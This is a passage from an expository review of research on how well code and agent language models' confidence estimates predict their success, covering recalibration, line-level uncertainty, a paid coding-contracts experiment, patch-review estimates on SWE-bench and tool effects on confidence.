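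Users who accept only a model's most confident programs without checking them do not always get more reliable code. On MBPP+, the most confident quarter of Qwen2.5-Coder's programs passed 80% of the time, against 66% for all its programs, but OpenCoder's most confident quarter did slightly worse than its full set. On BigCodeBench, none of CodeLlama's 114 most confident programs passed, whereas about seven of a random 114 would have.

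Instruction tuning, which trains a model to follow requests, raised the models' confidence in programs that failed their tests. OpenCoder's average token probability on failing MBPP+ programs rose from 0.87 to 0.92, with no clear change in AUROC. DeepSeek-Coder's confidence in failing programs also rose, but its AUROC increased from 0.44 to 0.57, so confidence can become more inflated while also better separating passing programs from failing ones.

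### Three attempted remedies

The first remedy was recalibration with Platt scaling and isotonic regression. For CodeLlama on BigCodeBench, this lowered the Brier score from 0.856 to 0.061. But the Brier skill score was only about 0.001, which means the recalibrated confidence was barely more accurate than a constant forecast of the base rate.

An example shows how both can be true. Suppose 40% of a model's programs pass and it states 95% confidence in every one. Its Brier score is

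0.4 × (1 − 0.95)² + 0.6 × 0.95² = 0.54

Now recalibrate it so that it always states 40%:

0.4 × (1 − 0.4)² + 0.6 × 0.4² = 0.24

The score has fallen by more than half, to 0.24, and the average confidence now matches the pass rate. But always predicting the pass rate would also score 0.24, so the skill score is zero.

When few programs pass, the constant forecast scores even better. At CodeLlama's 6.5% pass rate, it gets 0.065 × 0.935 = 0.061, the same as CodeLlama's score after recalibration. The best skill score after recalibration was 0.041, for Qwen2.5-Coder on MBPP+. Spiess and colleagues mention that the German weather service treats 0.05 as the minimum for a good forecast.

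Spiess and colleagues had encountered the same problem, which they named bucket collapse because recalibration moves all the answers into one confidence bin. Platt scaling cut their average ECE from 0.32 to 0.03, yet many of the skill scores were zero. The best was 0.15, so confidence in code is sometimes informative. But recalibration did not transfer well between tasks. A correction fitted to line completion lowered the average skill score from 0.12 to −1.28 when it was applied to writing whole functions.

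The second remedy was **repeated sampling**, in which each model wrote up to 50 programs for every MBPP+ problem. Most of the improvement came in the first few attempts. After 50, CodeLlama still had about 90 of the 378 problems unsolved, DeepSeek-Coder had about 57, and the other two models had 45 to 50 each. These figures overstate how well the method would work in practice, because they count a problem as solved if any of the 50 programs passes the hidden tests. A developer without those tests would still have to find the right program among the 50.

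The third test was a **prompt to abstain**, which told the model to answer only if it was more than 95% confident and otherwise to write "I don't know", which carried no penalty. OpenCoder was asked for a program to check whether a number is the difference of two squares, and instead of abstaining it wrote one that checked for a sum of two squares. Rathnasuriya and Yang say the other models behaved similarly but give no abstention rate, so this is much weaker evidence than the other two tests provide. The larger models in UtilityBench did respond to a similar instruction on factual questions.

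The study is therefore strong evidence against relying on token probabilities in small code models from 2023 and 2024, but it doesn't cover current frontier models or languages other than Python. *Do Code Models Suffer from the Dunning-Kruger Effect?* (2025) suggests that overconfidence would be worse in rare languages. Across 37 programming languages, models were most overconfident in those where they did worst, such as COBOL and Prolog. However, most of that evidence comes from multiple-choice questions, and the hard-easy effect would produce the same pattern.

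### Using what is special about code

Checking what the code does gives better signals. *Code Is More Than Text* (2026) combined three signals for five open models with 14 to 32 billion parameters. The first is uncertainty at the five least certain tokens, since a single wrong operator can break a program. The second is agreement among ten plans that the model writes in plain language, which avoids counting superficial differences in code as disagreement. The third is the share of ten tests, written by the model itself, that its program passes.

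Together they reached an average AUROC of 0.776, against 0.696 for the best method developed for ordinary text. Uncertainty measured on code tokens alone had an AUROC of 0.716, but on comments, which don't affect what a program does, it was 0.375, worse than chance. These scores only rank programs, so a developer would still need labelled examples to convert them into probabilities. If the model misread the task, its self-written tests can also contain the same mistake as the program.

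Training can also improve calibration, though a method that works in mathematics may not work for code. *Beyond Verbalized Confidence* compared several rewards on four sets of coding problems. Accuracy was about 50% with every reward, but average ECE was 0.315 with the ordinary reward for correctness, 0.228 with RLCR and 0.138 with CREDO. DCPO, which had cut calibration error sharply in mathematics, did no better than the ordinary reward, with an average ECE of 0.330.

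### Confidence that code is secure

*An Empirical Study of Security Calibration in Large Language Models for Code* (Siddiq, Rahman and Santos, 2026) tested whether models' stated confidence reflects the security of their code. GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Qwen3-Coder-Next each wrote 12,000 programs for 100 Python tasks designed to invite particular vulnerabilities. Each model then stated, in response to a separate request, the probability that its code was secure. Code counted as secure only if it passed the functional tests and withstood the test attacks.

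| | GPT-4o-mini | Gemini 2.0 Flash | Qwen3-Coder-Next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passes functional tests | 35.6% | 54.0% | 14.0% |
| Secure | 14.0% | 16.8% | 6.2% |
| Insecure, but given at least 0.8 confidence | 33.9% | 17.5% | 38.3% |
| Highest possible secure share above 0.8 | 29% | 49% | 14% |

The first three rows are shares of all the code. The last row follows from the two above it. Even if GPT-4o-mini gave all its secure programs at least 0.8 confidence, they would make up only 14.0 / (14.0 + 33.9) = 29% of the programs at that level. The real shares were probably lower. Baseline figures for 50 of the tasks imply that only 4% of GPT-4o-mini's high-confidence code was secure, along with 38% of Gemini's and none of Qwen's. (The paper also states that GPT-4o-mini's code above 0.8 was insecure about 33% of the time, but its formula divides by all the code, not just the high-confidence part.)

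Some of this overconfidence comes from how the question was worded. The prompt told the models to assume that their code passed the functional tests, but most of the code failed, and all failing code was counted as insecure. Only 14% of GPT-4o-mini's programs counted as secure overall, compared with 39% of those that passed. When Siddiq and colleagues left out the programs that failed, its ECE fell from 0.46 to 0.29, and the other two models improved by similar proportions. They present this filtering as a remedy, although it discards 46% to 86% of the code. Much of the improvement may simply come from scoring the models under the assumption the prompt gave them.

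The models' confidence that code works was even less accurate than their confidence that it is secure. ECE for functional correctness was about 0.57 for GPT-4o-mini, 0.43 for Gemini and 0.77 for Qwen, compared with 0.46, 0.25 and 0.41 for security in the main results. The paper's own comparison uses a second set of security figures, which are lower still. Siddiq and colleagues suggest that this is because a vulnerability is visible in the code, whereas a missing library or an unexpected setting shows up only when the program runs.

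A simpler explanation is that the models gave lower ratings for security. Their average confidence was above 90% that the code worked, but 60% or less that it was secure. Since little of the code was secure, lower ratings reduced the error whether or not the models could tell which programs were vulnerable. An AUROC would help show whether they could, but the paper doesn't report one.

Siddiq and colleagues also sent programs back to the models for repair when the recalibrated confidence that they were secure was below 0.5. At most 2.4% of these programs became secure. The repairs broke about 70% of the working programs from GPT-4o-mini and Qwen, and GPT-4o-mini's overall share of secure code fell from 6.9% to 3.7%. No model fixed a flaw that required replacing an unsafe function with a safe one.

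### Which lines are likely to be wrong

A developer can often fix faulty code but needs to know where to look. Suppose a 20-line program has 18 lines that are each 99.5% likely to be right and two that are each 60% likely. If errors are independent, the whole program has a 33% chance of being right. A developer who saw only that number would probably reject the program or read all of it. A probability for each line would let the developer check just the two doubtful ones, and fixing any errors there would raise the chance to 91%.

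To measure such probabilities, researchers need to know which lines are wrong, but a failed test doesn't identify them. Gros and Devanbu (2025), in *Localized Calibrated Uncertainty in Code Language Models*, had GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-Coder attempt 1,775 problems. When a program failed, they asked two stronger models to repair it with as few changes as possible, and kept the smallest repair that passed the tests. They counted any line the repair changed as wrong, even if, as in one program, the only error was a comparison sign.

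They compared several ways of estimating the probability that a line would survive unchanged. Sample agreement means writing the program five more times and counting how often each part reappears. A probe is a small classifier that takes a model's internal activations as input. Here, the activations come from either a 0.5- or a 7-billion-parameter model as it processes the finished code. The table gives skill scores after Platt scaling, both for all the problems and for only the functions from real GitHub projects.

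| Method | GPT-4o: all | GPT-4o: GitHub | Qwen2.5-Coder: all | Qwen2.5-Coder: GitHub |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest token probability in the line | 0.03 | 0.04 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Stated confidence for each line | 0.17 | 0.03 | 0.10 | 0.00 |
| Sample agreement | 0.13 | 0.19 | 0.13 | 0.13 |
| Probe, 0.5 billion parameters | 0.19 | 0.08 | 0.31 | 0.04 |
| Probe, 7 billion parameters | 0.22 | 0.05 | 0.33 | 0.01 |

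The probes did best overall, and even the tiny model could judge GPT-4o's code. But for the GitHub columns, Gros and Devanbu trained the probes only on the other kinds of problem, and the probes lost most of their skill. Some of that skill probably didn't come from judging individual lines. GPT-4o failed 15% of the problems in the easiest set and 76% of the GitHub ones, so a probe could score well overall just by recognising the kind of problem. Sample agreement needs no such training and was the best method on real projects, though it requires generating every program six times.

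*Generation Probabilities Are Not Enough* (2023) gives a plausible explanation for the weak result for token probability. When a model names a new variable, many names would do, so each gets a low probability even though none would be a mistake. The study instead used a separate model trained to predict which tokens a programmer would change or delete. Token probability may be more useful when a model edits existing code, because most of the text is copied and the few real decisions stand out. Lin, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-grained Approaches for Confidence Calibration of LLMs in Automated Code Revision*, tested 14 models on such edits and found that the lowest token probability was better calibrated than averages over the whole edit.

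Line-level confidence also helps most when mistakes are small. When the stronger models repaired GPT-4o's failed programs, they changed 16% to 18% of the tokens on the two simplest sets and 46% on competition problems. For a developer, checking nearly half of a program is little easier than reading all of it.

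## Paid coding contracts: an experiment on costly failure

*Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, by Casey Barkan, Sid Black and Oliver Sourbut, measures overconfidence in three experiments. In the main one, models choose whether to accept paid coding contracts that penalise failure, so an overconfident model loses money by accepting contracts it should decline. The other two involve no payments and test how well models predict their success before a short task and during a long one.

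### Predicting success before writing any code

Barkan and colleagues started with the 1,140 Python tasks in BigCodeBench, on which CodeLlama passed only 6.5% of the time. They asked a model to read each task and estimate its percentage chance of solving it in one attempt, warning that a later failure would be a very costly mistake. In a separate conversation, the model wrote the program, and they ran the benchmark's tests to check whether it worked.

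All the Llama, GPT and Claude models tested overestimated their success rate, but most could distinguish the tasks they would solve from those they would fail better than chance. More capable GPT and Llama models were not clearly less overconfident or better at telling these tasks apart. In the Claude family, overconfidence fell steadily from the weakest model to the strongest, and the ability to tell the tasks apart seemed to improve, although most Claude models were still worse at this than several models from the other two families.

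For this experiment and the contracts, Barkan and colleagues switched off reasoning in the models that offer it. With reasoning on, a model could solve a short task in full before giving its estimate, which would then no longer be a prediction. The results therefore apply only to estimates made without reasoning, and models might do better or worse with it on.

### Nine contracts in a row

In the main experiment, the model acts as a contractor. Each contract describes one BigCodeBench task, pays $1 for a program that passes all the tests, and charges $1 for one that doesn't. The model states its chance of success and accepts or declines. If it accepts, it writes the program and learns the result. It then sees its running total and the next offer, with the earlier conversation still in its context. The trial ends after nine contracts.

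The instructions tell the model to maximise profit and to decline any contract where it isn't confident. They also tell it to treat failure on an accepted contract as a sign of overconfidence and a reason to be more careful.

To build the contracts, Barkan and colleagues took 271 tasks that all their models had solved and 193 that all had failed. A series of nine contracts, each either solvable or unsolvable, can come in 2⁹ = 512 different orders. They filled every order with randomly chosen tasks and gave all 512 series to each model. Half the contracts at every position are therefore solvable, and the earlier ones give no clue about whether the next one is. (For GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out later, they replaced the tasks that didn't fit the pattern.)

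If a model accepts a share *a* of the solvable contracts and a share *b* of the unsolvable ones, its average profit in dollars is

Profit per contract = ½ × a − ½ × b = (a − b)/2

A model that accepts everything has a = b = 1 and earns nothing on average, because its wins and losses cancel. A model that declines everything also earns nothing. A model with perfect foresight has a = 1 and b = 0, so it earns $0.50 per contract, or $4.50 over a series of nine.

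GPT-4.1 learned almost nothing from its losses. Its stated confidence and the share of contracts it accepted hardly changed over the nine offers, and its profit stayed near zero. Claude Sonnet 3.5 became much more selective. By the fifth contract it was accepting about half of the offers, and its profit rose accordingly. (With 512 trials, chance alone can move an average profit by up to about nine cents either way, so small differences between models mean little.)

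Claude Sonnet 3.5 did not get better at telling solvable contracts from unsolvable ones. GPT-4.1 got slightly better, but this did not raise its profits because it accepted as many contracts as before. Like Sonnet 3.5, the other Claude Sonnet models and GPT-4.5 raised their profits substantially, mostly by accepting fewer contracts. Claude Opus 4 did worse than every Sonnet model, although it was larger than the Sonnets of its generation. At the ninth contract, every model's average estimate of its chance of success was still above 50%.

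A model that wrongly accepts a contract loses a dollar and is told about it, but a model that wrongly declines one is never told that it would have succeeded. This feedback can make an overconfident model more cautious, but it gives an overcautious model little reason to take more risks.

### Splitting the missing fifty cents

A profit below $0.50 can result from estimates that are too high, from estimates that don't separate good contracts from bad, or from both. Barkan and colleagues don't put a figure on each part, but an invented example shows how to do it. Suppose a model receives 100 contracts, half of them solvable, and gives only three different estimates:

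| Stated confidence | Contracts | Solvable | Unsolvable | Profit if it accepts them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 40 | 30 | 10 | +$20 |
| 80% | 40 | 16 | 24 | −$8 |
| 60% | 20 | 4 | 16 | −$12 |

The model's average confidence is 82%, but its true success rate is 50%. Because the reward for success equals the penalty for failure, a contract is worth accepting only if the chance of success is above 50%. A model that acts on these confidence estimates therefore accepts every contract and, on average, earns nothing.

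If the estimates were calibrated, they would be 75%, 40% and 20%. The model would then accept only the contracts in the top row and earn $20, or $0.20 per contract. Perfect foresight would earn $50, or $0.50 per contract. The shortfall therefore splits as follows:

$0.50 = $0.20 from overconfidence + $0.30 from weak discrimination

These two parts are the calibration regret and grouping regret defined earlier. Perez-Lebel and colleagues prove that no rule based only on the stated estimates can recover any of the $0.30.

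Calibration alone doesn't produce a profit here. A model that can't tell the contracts apart and correctly states 50% for each one makes an average profit of zero, because *a* equals *b* whether it accepts all of them, none of them or a random half. For that model, the whole $0.50 is due to weak discrimination. Accepting half the contracts, as Claude Sonnet 3.5 learned to do, is profitable only if that half contains more solvable tasks than unsolvable ones.

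At the other extreme, the model described earlier that states 99% when it is right and 98% when it is wrong would also earn nothing at a 50% threshold, but its whole shortfall would come from overconfidence.

AUROC sets a ceiling on what a better cut-off can achieve. Any cut-off divides the contracts into accepted and declined, and the AUROC of that two-way division is 0.5 + (a − b)/2, which is 0.5 plus the profit. As long as the success rate rises with stated confidence, the full range of estimates has an AUROC at least as high as any such division. So

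Best profit per contract ≤ AUROC − 0.5

The estimates in the table have an AUROC of 0.73, which caps the profit at $0.23, slightly above the $0.20 that the best cut-off earns. A model with an AUROC of 0.6 could earn at most $0.10 per contract, however well calibrated it was. This cap also limits how much a model like Claude Sonnet 3.5, whose discrimination stayed the same while its acceptance rate fell, can gain from experience.

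### Did the estimates cause the bad decisions?

A model might lose money because its estimates are wrong or because it ignores them when deciding which contracts to take. To find out which, Barkan and colleagues checked whether each model followed a consistent cut-off, accepting contracts above a certain level of stated confidence and declining those below it. A sensible contractor may take more or less risk depending on how much it has won or lost so far, so they fitted a separate cut-off to the decisions each model made at each running total. These cut-offs correctly predicted nearly all of every model's decisions.

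They then worked out how much each model seemed to value money. At the cut-off p, a rational contractor is indifferent between accepting and declining, so if u(w) is the value it places on a total of w dollars,

p × u(w + 1) + (1 − p) × u(w − 1) = u(w)

Suppose a model with a total of zero has a cut-off of 80%. Setting u(0) = 0 and u(1) = 1 gives 0.8 + 0.2 × u(−1) = 0, so u(−1) = −4. Losing a dollar therefore counts four times as much for this model as winning one. Repeating the calculation at each total gives the whole utility curve. Every model's curve rose with money, as it should, and showed risk aversion, which was weaker once the model had lost more than about $2.

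Barkan and colleagues conclude that the models' decisions are roughly rational given their own estimates, and that bad decisions come from inaccurate estimates. The evidence for a consistent cut-off is strong, but "rational" here is a lenient standard. The instructions were to maximize profit, which requires a cut-off of 50%. A model with a cut-off of 80% counts as rational only because the definition allows any degree of risk aversion.

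Risk aversion can also hide overconfidence. With a cut-off of 90%, the model in the table would accept only the top row and earn the full $0.20, even though its estimates are still inflated. If someone then corrected the estimates to 75%, 40% and 20% without changing the cut-off, the model would decline everything and earn nothing. Anyone who recalibrates a cautious model therefore has to adjust its cut-off as well. A high cut-off probably also explains how Claude Sonnet 3.5's acceptance rate could fall so far when its confidence fell only a little. If many estimates are just above the cut-off, lowering them by a few points makes the model decline those contracts.

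The causal claim has another weakness. The model gave its estimate and its decision in one line, so it may have chosen a number to suit a decision it was already inclined to make. This is a real possibility because Kumaran found that stated confidence tracks a readiness to commit better than correctness. A better test would be to collect the estimate in a separate conversation, or to give the model a different estimate and see whether its decision changes.

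This result also has to be reconciled with that of Wang and colleagues, whose models kept answering almost every question as the penalty for errors rose. Every contract had the same $1 reward and $1 penalty, so the experiment shows that models have a confidence cut-off for accepting contracts, but not whether they would raise it if failure cost $10. The contract instructions also explicitly told the models to decline when they weren't confident.

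### Giving a model its track record

Other experiments have used a model's past results to correct its confidence. In *REHEARSE*, Fang, Zhao and colleagues (2025) had four models play a 50-question game about common misconceptions. Each answer earned or lost points under a version of log loss. The researchers then put the full record of the game in front of new questions on other subjects.

The record alone lowered average ECE from 0.311 to 0.279 and raised AUROC only from 0.641 to 0.658. Asking the models to reason step by step without the record lowered ECE to 0.166, largely because they got more answers right. Fang and colleagues got the lowest ECE, 0.130, by combining the two. As with the contracts, experience changed the models' overall confidence more than it helped them identify their errors.

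Fradkin and Krishnan (2026), in *MarketBench*, tested the effect on money. They asked six models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, to estimate their chances of fixing 93 real software bugs, and then simulated an auction for each job. The simulation draws a price between $0 and $1. If that price is at least the model's break-even price, the model takes the job, earning the price if it succeeds and losing $2 if it fails. For a stated probability p,

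Break-even price = [token cost + $2 × (1 − p)] / p

GPT-5.2 estimated its chance of fixing a bug at 63% on average, but it fixed 81% of them. Leaving out token costs, a job with a 63% chance of success breaks even at $1.17, which is more than the auction ever pays, while one with an 81% chance breaks even at $0.47. The model therefore took only 5% of the jobs and earned $0.006 per task, compared with the $0.385 it would have earned if it had known exactly which bugs it could fix. It lost nearly all the possible profit because it was underconfident, so a low profit doesn't prove that a model is overconfident unless its estimates are also too high.

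Fradkin and Krishnan then showed each model a summary of its record on the other tasks, including its success rate and the error in its estimates. Average ECE fell from 0.107 to 0.062, but average profit went from $0.085 to $0.082 per task. They attribute the lack of improvement in profit to the models' limited ability to predict which particular tasks they could do, which a summary of past results can't provide.

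The profit averages may be unreliable, because one of the original figures looks wrong. Gemini 3 Pro Preview, the most overconfident model, reportedly earned $0.303 per task, far more than any other model. But it took 85% of the jobs and failed on 19% of the tasks, and judging by its Brier skill score, it was about as confident on those failures as on the rest. Penalties should then have cost it about $0.33 per task, leaving a profit nearer $0.06.

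### Confidence during a long repair

For their last experiment, Barkan and colleagues used 499 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, in which a model must fix a reported problem in an existing software project. The model could make up to 70 tool calls, a limit it rarely reached, and it estimated its chance of success after each call and again after submitting its work. The researchers told the model that they were testing the accuracy of these estimates, not its success at the repairs.

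The experiment tested five OpenAI and five Claude configurations, four of them with reasoning switched on. All the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked, although Barkan and colleagues had expected estimates to improve with experience of the task. Only GPT-4o, the weakest model, became much less overconfident. Discrimination was clearly better after submission than after the first call for only four of the ten: GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o1 and GPT-5.1 without reasoning. Reasoning models did no better than the others, and sometimes did worse.

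The Claude Sonnet models' discrimination improved early, then fell below its starting level. Their confidence rose quickly on tasks they would solve and slowly on tasks they would fail. Suppose a model starts at 70% on every task. After ten calls, it might be at 90% on the tasks it will solve and 72% on those it won't, a clear separation. If both groups reach 92% by the fortieth call, the model's average confidence has kept rising but its confidence no longer distinguishes the two groups.

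One possible reason is that a model is biased toward its own work. *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (2026), a concurrent study, suggests that agents judging finished work may be swayed by reasoning that looks familiar. However, several Claude Sonnet models separated successes from failures much better after they had submitted their work and reflected on it, so the problem may partly be the difficulty of estimating success during the task.

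This experiment put no price on tool calls or failed repairs, so it doesn't measure what the rising confidence costs. It does suggest that a simple rule for saving money, such as abandoning a task when the model's confidence drops below 50%, would often fail with these Claude models, because their confidence tended to rise on the tasks they went on to fail.

### How far the results reach

The contracts included only tasks that all the original models could do or that none of them could, which left out the other 676 tasks, or 59% of the benchmark. A model could therefore do well by recognising that a task was hard for language models in general, without knowing anything about its own abilities. *LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition* (2026) gives a reason to think that models do this. It asked models to judge, yes or no, whether they could solve each problem, and concludes that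 these judgements come from a mechanism the models share. The same estimates might earn less on tasks where models differ.

The experiments also had no human comparison, so they can't show whether a programmer offered the same contracts would do better. Barkan and colleagues cite work by Cash and colleagues in which models predicted their own success at trivia and at interpreting drawings about as well as people did, or better, but neither task is much like programming.

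All the models date from 2025 or earlier, but newer ones still overestimate their chances of success before starting a task. In *Blind Spots*, GLM-5.2, a strong open model from 2026, overestimated its success on two sets of command-line tasks by 13 and 15 points. Two models with 9 billion parameters overestimated theirs by 22 to 41 points.

*Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra on open problems in geometric analysis. The model chose problems that it estimated it had at least a 50% chance of resolving, and 87 remained after an audit. Its estimates averaged 62%, but it resolved only nine problems (10%). The estimates still ranked resolved problems above unresolved ones more often than chance would (AUROC 0.71). Letting the model choose probably widened the gap between confidence and accuracy, because the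 list was bound to favour problems whose difficulty the model had underestimated.

Under the coding contracts' terms, accepting all 87 problems would have won $9 and lost $78, an average loss of $0.79 per problem. The model failed more often than it succeeded in every ten-point band of stated confidence, so with calibrated estimates for those bands it would have declined every problem and earned nothing. Perfect foresight would have earned $0.10 per problem. Overconfidence would therefore account for $0.79 of the $0.90 shortfall from perfect foresight, and weak discrimination for the rest.

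## Coding and tool-using agents: estimates before, during and after a task

An agent that repairs software or researches a question may take dozens of actions before anyone can tell whether it has succeeded. *Proper Scoring Rules for Agentic Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) treats its confidence at step t as an estimate of

qₜ = P(the task eventually succeeds | everything that has happened up to step t)

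During a run, an agent's estimated probability of success should fall after a harmful action, such as deleting a needed file, and rise when the agent finds useful evidence. Researchers compare every estimate in a run with the same final outcome, 1 for success or 0 for failure.

Confidence in a whole run is hard to calculate from confidence in its individual steps. A run of 20 steps, each with a 95% chance of being right, succeeds only 36% of the time if errors are independent and any error is fatal. Real agents can undo some mistakes, while other mistakes spoil everything that follows. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) therefore defines calibration for the whole run. For example, of the runs that reach step t with 70% confidence, 70% must eventually succeed. This must hold at each step separately, so that overconfidence early in a run can't cancel out underconfidence near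 the end.

### Reviewing patches from the same model

*Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, by Jean Kaddour and colleagues, collected estimates of an agent's chance of success before, during and after its work. GPT-5.2-Codex, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 each attempted 100 random tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a set of software repairs that change 107 lines in four files on average. A separate agent built on the same model made the estimates. Before the work, this agent could read the task and the existing code. Afterwards it could also read the finished patch (the proposed change to the code). The study did not let it run anything, to keep it from seeing the test results.

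| | GPT-5.2-Codex | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks solved | 35% | 22% | 27% |
| Mean estimate before the work | 70% | 99% | 64% |
| Mean estimate for the finished patch | 73% | 77% | 61% |
| Mean estimate after a search for bugs | 61% | 62% | 47% |
| AUROC before the work | 0.62 | 0.53 | 0.64 |
| AUROC for the finished patch | 0.58 | 0.51 | 0.55 |
| AUROC after a search for bugs | 0.55 | 0.57 | 0.64 |

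If a team gains one point from each good patch and loses one from each bad patch, accepting all of GPT's patches would bring 35 points in gains and 65 in losses per 100 patches, a net loss of 0.30 points per patch. The net loss would be 0.46 points per patch with Claude and 0.56 with Gemini. Accepting only patches with an estimated chance of success of at least 70% wouldn't protect the team much, because the reviewers gave 72% of the failed patches an estimate that high.

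For all three models, the estimates made before the work separated successes from failures slightly better than those made afterwards. The evidence is weak, because the 95% confidence intervals for AUROC overlap. GPT's interval is 0.50 to 0.75 before the work and 0.46 to 0.70 after it, and Claude's is 0.49 to 0.78 before and 0.42 to 0.67 after. Even if there were no real difference, three independent models would all show this pattern one time in eight.

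Kaddour and colleagues suggest that a plausible patch distracts the reviewer from the difficulty of the task. One task was to support a new dark-mode setting in a web browser. Before starting, the agent estimated a 45% chance of success because the solution depended on the exact name of a setting it could not look up. After reading a patch whose logic seemed sound, the reviewer estimated an 82% chance, but the patch failed. The reviewer was not allowed to run the code, and doing so might have revealed the failure.

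Favouritism towards a model's own work doesn't explain the overconfidence. On average across 25 tasks, GPT was 74% confident in its own patches and 51% confident in Gemini's, while Gemini was 72% confident in its own and 91% confident in GPT's.

### Lower estimates or better ones

Kaddour and colleagues also told reviewers to look for bugs before giving an estimate. This reduced ECE from 0.42 to 0.30 for GPT, from 0.66 to 0.53 for Gemini and from 0.37 to 0.24 for Claude, but raised the cost of a review from $0.23 to $0.52. One patch that failed was a one-line change adding a field to the data a program fetches. The ordinary reviewer gave it an 85% chance of being correct, while the bug-hunting reviewer gave it 25% after noticing that another function would still leave the field out of the output.

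An overconfident reviewer's ECE can improve because all its estimates fall, or because its estimates fall further for bad patches than for good ones. Only the second change helps people choose between patches. GPT's estimates fell by 11 points on patches that worked and 12 points on those that didn't, so searching for bugs made it less confident but no better at telling good patches from bad ones. Gemini's estimates fell by 5 points on working patches and 18 on failing ones, and Claude's fell by 8 and 16. The larger falls on failing patches suggest that these two models found relevant faults, although neither difference is statistically clear.

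For GPT, Platt scaling of the ordinary estimates reduced the ECE to 0.01, far lower than the search for bugs did. That figure may be optimistic, since 100 tasks are few for both fitting a curve and testing it. Platt scaling also keeps the patches in the same order, so the AUROC stays at 0.58. With discrimination that weak, most of the recalibrated estimates must be close to 35%, the share of tasks GPT solved.

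Suppose accepting a good patch gains a team one point and accepting a bad one loses one point. A reviewer that gives every patch about a 35% chance of being good would then reject them all. Per 100 patches, this avoids the net loss of 30 points from accepting everything, but it also gives up the 35 points from the good patches. To gain any of those points, the reviewer needs evidence that differs between good and bad patches, such as a real bug or a failed test. Searching for bugs did not produce enough such evidence. Claude's reviews had the best Brier score of the three models, 0.26, but a constant forecast of 27% would have scored better, at 0.20.

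### Doubts halfway through

Kaddour and colleagues also had an agent read the record of each run when it was 25%, 50% and 75% complete. The table gives the mean estimate and the AUROC.

| Share of the run completed | GPT-5.2-Codex | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 67%, 0.53 | 87%, 0.49 | 58%, 0.62 |
| 50% | 63%, 0.51 | 80%, 0.64 | 37%, 0.52 |
| 75% | 47%, 0.53 | 67%, 0.64 | 17%, 0.52 |

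Confidence fell as the runs went on, but by about as much in successful runs as in failing ones. Claude's fell slightly more in successful runs (46 points) than in failing ones (38 points). Claude solved 27% of the tasks, and its average confidence went from 31 points above that rate to 10 points below it, reaching 17% at the last checkpoint. Its ECE was lowest at the halfway point, mainly because its average confidence was then close to the true success rate as it fell. A rule that stopped runs when confidence dropped below 50% would have ended many of Claude's successful runs along with the failing ones.

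In Barkan and colleagues' repair experiment, by contrast, the Claude Sonnet models grew more confident as they worked. They judged their own progress, whereas here a separate agent read the record with a prompt that mentioned signs of confusion. Whether confidence rises or falls during a task may therefore depend on who gives the estimate and how the question is worded.

Confidence stated midway through a task also predicts success poorly in online research. Li, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Last Step Matters*, had five open models answer hard questions using a search engine and web pages, and state their confidence at every step. Confidence at the end of a run separated right answers from wrong ones well, with an average AUROC of 0.85, but the AUROC was only 0.60 halfway through and still below 0.70 at the 90% point. The models were overconfident throughout. Halfway through, their confidence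 averaged 77%, but only 31% of the runs succeeded. Their ECE was still 0.34 at the end. *BrowseConf* (2025) also found that confidence was useful for ranking answers but too high. At most 53% of the answers its web agents gave with 90% to 94% confidence were right.

Li and colleagues attribute the weak early signal to changes of direction. In one run, the agent had to identify a headmaster who had taught a future Nobel laureate and later became an ambassador. Its confidence fell from 70% to 55% over four searches as it tried different combinations of clues. The next page it opened was about the right man, and its confidence rose to 85%. A rule that stopped the run when confidence fell below 60% would have ended it just before the agent opened that page. On BrowseComp, the source of this question, 87% of runs contained at least one such change of direction.

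Early confidence was more informative on command-line tasks, with AUROCs of 0.66 to 0.78 at the halfway point for three models. Li and colleagues suggest that this is because commands change files, so an early mistake is harder to recover from than a useless search. At the end, the models' AUROCs were 0.79 to 0.87, far better than those of the reviewers in Kaddour and colleagues' study. The two studies used different tasks, and the command-line agents could run their work and see what happened, while the reviewers could only read it.

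For research tasks, Li and colleagues recommend letting the agent finish and starting again if its final confidence is low. With a similar number of steps, restarting gave more right answers than pausing to reconsider whenever confidence dropped during the run, in all six combinations of two models and three question sets. A live monitor would also face the problem that both studies measured progress as a share of the completed run, which is unknown while the agent is still working.

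### Search results and error messages

The kind of tool also affects confidence. Xuan, Zeng and colleagues compared web search with running code in *The Confidence Dichotomy* (ACL 2026). They tested Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model, without a tool, with a prompt to use one, and after reinforcement learning that taught it to use one. To compare confidence on the same questions, they averaged it only over those the model got wrong in all three settings. The table gives accuracy on all questions, then this average confidence.

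| Question set | Tool | No tool | Prompted to use it | Trained to use it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | Search | 15.5%, 88% | 34.3%, 90% | 43.1%, 95% |
| HotpotQA | Search | 18.7%, 86% | 22.4%, 91% | 27.4%, 97% |
| AIME 2024 | Code | 12.2%, 97% | 4.4%, 92% | 18.2%, 87% |
| AIME 2025 | Code | 15.7%, 97% | 5.8%, 90% | 19.8%, 88% |
| MATH-500 | Code | 63.4%, 97% | 48.6%, 91% | 77.0%, 89% |

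The model became more confident in its wrong answers when it used search and less confident in them when it used code. Xuan and colleagues attribute this to the tools' feedback. Faulty code often stops with an error message, but a search nearly always returns something, and a page that shares words with the question can look like support for a wrong answer. The experiment doesn't isolate this cause, because the model used search only for factual questions and code only for mathematics.

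Search made the model more confident in its wrong answers, but that didn't necessarily widen the overconfidence gap, because search also made the model right more often. On Natural Questions, the gap without search was about 72 points, assuming the model was as confident on the questions it got right as on those it got wrong. After training with search, the expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.53, or 53 points. On HotpotQA, the same estimate is 67 points without search, and the ECE with search was 0.70, or 70 points. On Natural Questions, search therefore left fewer wrong answers, but the model's higher confidence made them harder to recognise.

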